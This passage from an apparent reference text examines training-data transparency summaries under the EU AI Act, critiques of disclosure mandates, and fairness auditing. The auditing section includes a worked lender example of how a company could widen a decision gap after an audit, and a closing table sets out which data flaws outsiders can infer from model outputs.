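A published summary can reveal little about a model's training data, as OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 shows. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares it with those for other models. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, along with images, audio and video, and lists public datasets and data from users of products such as ChatGPT and Codex among its sources. The disclosure about user data is informative because several developers say they used none. The size band is uninformative because it also includes SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters.

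Readers can't tell from a size range and a list of source types whether GPT-5.5 was trained on much African American Language (AAL), or whether a blocklist removed pages about gay people. The form also gives the date of the newest data, but a dataset with some recent text can still be mostly old, as the RedPajama model's outdated knowledge of Wikipedia showed.

More developers are now publishing summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a site that grew out of their work, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which build open models, received some of the highest grades. GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-6 Astra each got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

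These grades assess the document, using 242 questions on criteria such as clarity, completeness and ease of access. A developer could earn an A+ for describing a badly skewed dataset well. Outsiders also can't confirm most of the answers. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the data.

### Selection decisions, secrecy and cost

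In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that even a more detailed list of sources would not make developers accountable. Readers could see what is in a dataset but not why, so they couldn't challenge the reasons. Curators make decisions by trial and error, but the documentation later presents them as an orderly sequence, as if there had been no alternatives. Orr gives the example of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which don't disclose how their web crawlers choose which pages to collect. Research on other crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked pages from English-language institutions.

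Orr is right that selection matters. C4's blocklist removed a much larger share of documents in AAL than in White-aligned English, which a list of C4's sources would not have revealed. But Orr underrates access to the contents. Dodge and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the text before and after filtering, and didn't need to know why the curators had chosen that blocklist. The reasons matter later, when someone has to decide whether to keep the filter.

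One of developers' arguments for disclosing less is that their selection methods are trade secrets. xAI sued over the California law, arguing that it violates the US Constitution by taking trade secrets (Fifth Amendment) and compelling speech (First Amendment). A federal court ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The Commission partly accepts the secrecy argument. On its form, developers do not have to give the proportions of different sources or explain exactly how they curate data, and they have to say little about licensed collections. Orr points out that developers also benefit from silence because a detailed list could help copyright holders sue them.

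Privacy is a stronger argument against releasing the data itself. The public image collection CommonPool still shows many real faces after automatic blurring. Cost matters too, especially for small companies, which have to list only 5% of their crawled domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer, starting with the top domains. For models released before August 2025, developers may leave gaps if finding the information would be disproportionately difficult, provided they explain why.

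None of these arguments is a convincing reason to withhold summary figures. A developer could use a random sample to estimate what percentage of the text in each language or dialect its filters removed, and publish the results without releasing any documents or the filters' exact rules. Competitors would learn a little about the filters, and some dialect labels would be wrong, but outsiders would have figures to check.

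### Changing a model after an audit

Outsiders can also test the model's decisions without the data. This works only if the company keeps using the model they tested. In *Fairness Auditing*, published in August 2026, Verma and colleagues calculated how much a company could change a model without changing its answers to any of the audit's questions.

In their setting, an auditor chooses up to $B$ people from a dataset and sees the model's decision on each. The company can then switch to any model that makes the same decisions about those people. The measure of unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. To widen it as much as possible, the company would approve everyone it had refused in the favoured group and refuse everyone it had approved in the other. If there are $N$ such people, and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, then

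$$\text{possible increase in the gap}\;\ge\;\max\Big\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\Big\}$$

Each question can protect at most one of the $N$ people. When the groups are equal in size, the best possible audit leaves exactly this much room.

The invented lender from the start of this reference approved 620 of 1,000 applicants in Group A and 420 of 1,000 in Group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The lender could widen the gap by approving any of the 380 people it refused in Group A or refusing any of the 420 it approved in Group B, so $N$ is 800. With no audit, it could approve all of Group A and none of Group B. The table shows what an audit of 200 people would prevent.

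| How the auditor chooses 200 people | How many of the 800 it covers | Largest gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 80 on average | 92 points |
| 100 from each group, with a gap within 5 points of the true one | 125 | 87.5 points |
| Only from the 800 | 200 | 80 points |

The last method protects the most people but misrepresents the model, since it selects only refused people from Group A and only approved people from Group B. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider auditors whose sample must show roughly the true gap, as in the middle row. But their measure ignores which group is ahead, and the sample that covers 125 people wrongly shows Group B ahead by 25 points. If the sample also had to show the right group ahead, it could cover only 85 people, barely more than a random sample.

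Choosing the best questions also requires knowing in advance which people the model approves, and an outsider who can ask only 200 questions doesn't know this. Verma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Godinot and colleagues that no method based on questions alone can beat random sampling if the model is flexible enough.

These are worst cases. A lender that refused all its good customers in Group B would lose money, and an ordinary model can't change its decisions about hundreds of people independently. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regressions and small neural networks, the gaps grew much less than the theory allows. With a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, about 50 questions left the company very little room to widen the gap. Choosing cases near the model's dividing line between yes and no worked better than choosing at random, especially for neural networks. But a company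 that wanted to cheat could get around these limits by storing the audited answers in a table and using a different model for everyone else.

The proof covers a single audit before deployment. Verma and colleagues suggest studying repeated audits, monitoring during use, and independent sources of information. Testing the live product through ordinary customer accounts would make cheating harder, because the company would not know which applications came from an auditor.

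### Which flaws show up in a model's answers

Even when the company is honest, some flaws in the data are much easier to infer from answers than others.

| Flaw in the data | What an outsider can test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts | Questions about dated events; perplexity, if the developer provides word probabilities | How many outdated copies the data contains |
| Rare groups | Error rates for each group on a separate test set | Whether scarcity caused the errors |
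| Shortcuts | Answers to examples that differ only in the suspected cue | Cues that nobody suspects |
| Proxy labels | Predictions against the true outcome, if someone has measured it | Which label the developer used |
| Stereotypes | Decisions on applications that differ only in the person's group | Which part of training produced them |
| Filters | Weak performance on the kind of text they may have removed | Whether a filter removed it |

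The evidence is clearest when the data has a distinctive effect on the model's output. For example, GPT-4's adjustment of kidney function estimates for Black patients almost exactly matched the one in the retired 2009 formula.

Most errors have several possible causes. *Gender Shades*, for example, found large gaps in error rates between groups but could not establish their cause. Proportions in a model's output may also differ from those in its training data. If a chatbot uses "she" for 84% of nurses, the share in its training text may have been 84%, or it may have been smaller and a low temperature setting increased it.

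Filters are the hardest source of bias to detect from outside. If a model handles African American Language (AAL) badly, a filter may have removed most of the examples, or the crawl may have collected few. Annotators may also have marked harmless posts in the dialect as offensive during post-training. Each cause needs a different fix, and only someone with the developer's records can tell which cause is responsible.
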